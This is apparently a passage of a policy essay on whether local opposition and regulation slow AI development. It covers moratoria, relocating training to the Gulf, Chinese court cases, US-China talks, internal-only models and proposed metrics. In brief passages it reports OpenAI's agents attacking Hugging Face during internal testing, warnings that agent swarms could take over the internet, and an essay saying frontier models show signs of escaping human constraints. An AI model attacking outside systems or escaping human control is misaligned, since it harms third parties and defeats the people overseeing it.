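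The timing also suggests that opposition was not the original cause of the Gulf deals. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, report that American communities passed 8 moratoria in June 2025, the month after Trump's announcement, and 173 in June 2026. Their count is higher than the University of Virginia's, but by both counts most of the resistance came after the deals, though it could still influence the next round of them.

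So far companies have mostly responded by trying to overcome opposition at home. OpenAI, Blackstone and SoftBank formed a group to lobby against state limits on data centres, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026). *Big Tech's charm offensive to get data centres built* (Stan, 2026) describes efforts to win over towns, which have had mixed results.

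If opposition did push computing abroad, training would be the easiest part to move. Brookings explains that a chatbot works better when its servers are near its users, whereas a training run can take place almost anywhere. Moving training to the Gulf would carry its own risks, though. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, and host governments could use their control over such sites as leverage in a dispute.

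Moving the chips abroad also provides only a partial escape from American pressure. A company that uses a site in Abu Dhabi avoids opposition from local voters in the United States, but it still has offices, staff and customers there, so moving a training run would not put it beyond the reach of the lawsuits it now faces. An American court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models wherever the computers are. The US government also controls exports of the chips.

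### Pressure inside China

Chinese AI companies face complaints like those made in America, and some of the people complaining have won. In 2019 a law professor, Guo Bing, sued a Hangzhou safari park that wanted to scan his face for his annual pass. The courts ordered the park to delete his face and fingerprint data, and in 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued rules for similar cases.

Workers have won cases too. Beijing arbitrators ruled for a man who had collected map data until his employer automated the job, finding that adopting AI was the company's own business decision and did not justify dismissing him. A Hangzhou court later sided with a worker who had refused a lower-paid post after AI took over his tasks.

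In 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI service liable for generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman and ordered it to prevent further copies. The rights holder also asked for Ultraman pictures to be removed from the training data, but the court refused because the service hadn't trained the model itself.

Public anger can work faster than the courts. After a magazine investigation in 2020 described delivery riders risking their lives to meet deadlines set by an algorithm, the two largest delivery companies promised within days to give riders more time. In February 2026 ByteDance suspended a feature of its video model Seedance 2.0 after a well-known video blogger showed that it could imitate his voice from a photo of his face.

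These victories all changed how companies used a system or designed a product. Going further would probably take organised groups, which the Chinese state restricts. Advocacy groups generally have to register and find an official sponsor, and workers can't form unions outside the state-controlled federation. In 2021 police detained Chen Guojiang, who had organised delivery riders online. Under these restrictions, a protest group like PauseAI seems unlikely to emerge in China.

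The race argument is right that campaigners can press American companies in ways they can't press Chinese ones. But the Chinese government can restrain its companies without any campaign, and its willingness to do so is the more important question.

### Beijing's concerns and the talks with Washington

Late in 2026 there were signs that China might tighten its own controls on AI. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. The same month Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

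In September the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had urged them to use the dialogue to discuss slowing development as well as the risk of losing control of models. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". He gave no details, and neither side has announced a limit on training.

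These statements weaken the second step of the race argument, because they suggest that China might not carry on regardless. They also make a conditional pause slightly more realistic. Fudan University in Shanghai analysed Anthropic's proposal for such a pause and stressed that both countries would probably have to take part. American campaigners could therefore press their own government to negotiate a limit, instead of pressing one company to accept it first. An agreement that inspectors could check would still be much better evidence than an essay, because both governments have a strong reason to talk about restraint while building as fast as they can.

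### Models that stay inside the company

A company can benefit from a model without releasing it. Once training is finished, staff can run the model on the company's own servers to write code, run experiments, produce training examples and grade its successor's answers. They can also distil it into a smaller model for the public and keep the stronger one internal.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but the increase would still be large even if the August figure were six times too high.

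METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models without taking payment from their developers, examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed roughly 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Amodei published his call to slow down while the assessment was under way.

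The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

Outsiders know little about how far unreleased models are ahead of public ones. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models worried many of their employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. The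 public learned of that disagreement in November.

Many rules don't apply before a model is released. The European Union's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and China's 2023 rules on generative AI don't cover models that a company hasn't offered to the public. California's SB 53 requires reports on internal use but doesn't limit that use.

Suppose campaigners persuade a state to block the release of the next model from Larkfield, the invented chatbot company, for six months. Larkfield could still let its engineers use the model and give them some of the chips it had set aside for customers. Development would then speed up while the public saw a delay. Judging by Anthropic's 2025 spending, moving all its customer computing to research would have increased its research computing by about two-thirds.

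### Why secrecy has a price

Larkfield would still lose $2 billion from the delay and would have to replace that money. The money Anthropic raised before it filed to sell shares would have covered less than a fifth of its compute commitments, even if it had spent none of it. The rest has to come from customers or new investors, and investors eventually expect revenue from customers. A short release delay may therefore not affect training, but a long one would probably reduce it. The effect would be weaker at Google, which can pay for AI with advertising revenue.

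Investors and staff also make complete secrecy difficult. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose serious risks, and worried employees talk to reporters. Amodei has promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and says they have started work. That would help outsiders check what happens before release, but Anthropic still has a say in what the evaluators can publish. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that material had been redacted, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

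Internal work can also injure outsiders, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and California's lawsuit shows that a state can then sue a company over models it never released. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet. But a court can usually act only after something has escaped. If OpenAI seals its tests properly, it will no longer cause the kind of injury that led to the lawsuit, and it can train just as fast.

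### Telling restraint from relocation

A cancelled data centre or a late release isn't enough to show that development has slowed. Outsiders would also need figures on what companies are doing elsewhere and in private.

| What to measure | If the work has only moved | If development has slowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New computing power by country | Growth abroad replaces what the United States lost | Growth falls overall |
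| How a company divides its compute | Less for customers, as much or more for research | Less for research too |
| Share of research that AI leads | Keeps rising while releases are late | Levels off |
| Training loss of unreleased models | Keeps falling at the usual rate | Falls more slowly |
| Chinese progress | Continues at the same pace | Slows as well |

Training loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first large training run, and lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's training-loss record in November 2026. He suggested that each developer promise not to pass certain levels until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The measure's main advantage is that it applies to unreleased models as well as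 released ones, but it misses everything that models gain from post-training.

Anthropic has begun publishing the figures in the second and third rows, and expects them to shift if companies agree to slow down. The figures would be most useful if OpenAI, Google and others published them too, and an outsider checked them before and after a major court order or a new law. A company that had slowed down would have good reason to want that check, since its rivals would be unlikely to follow if they had only its word.
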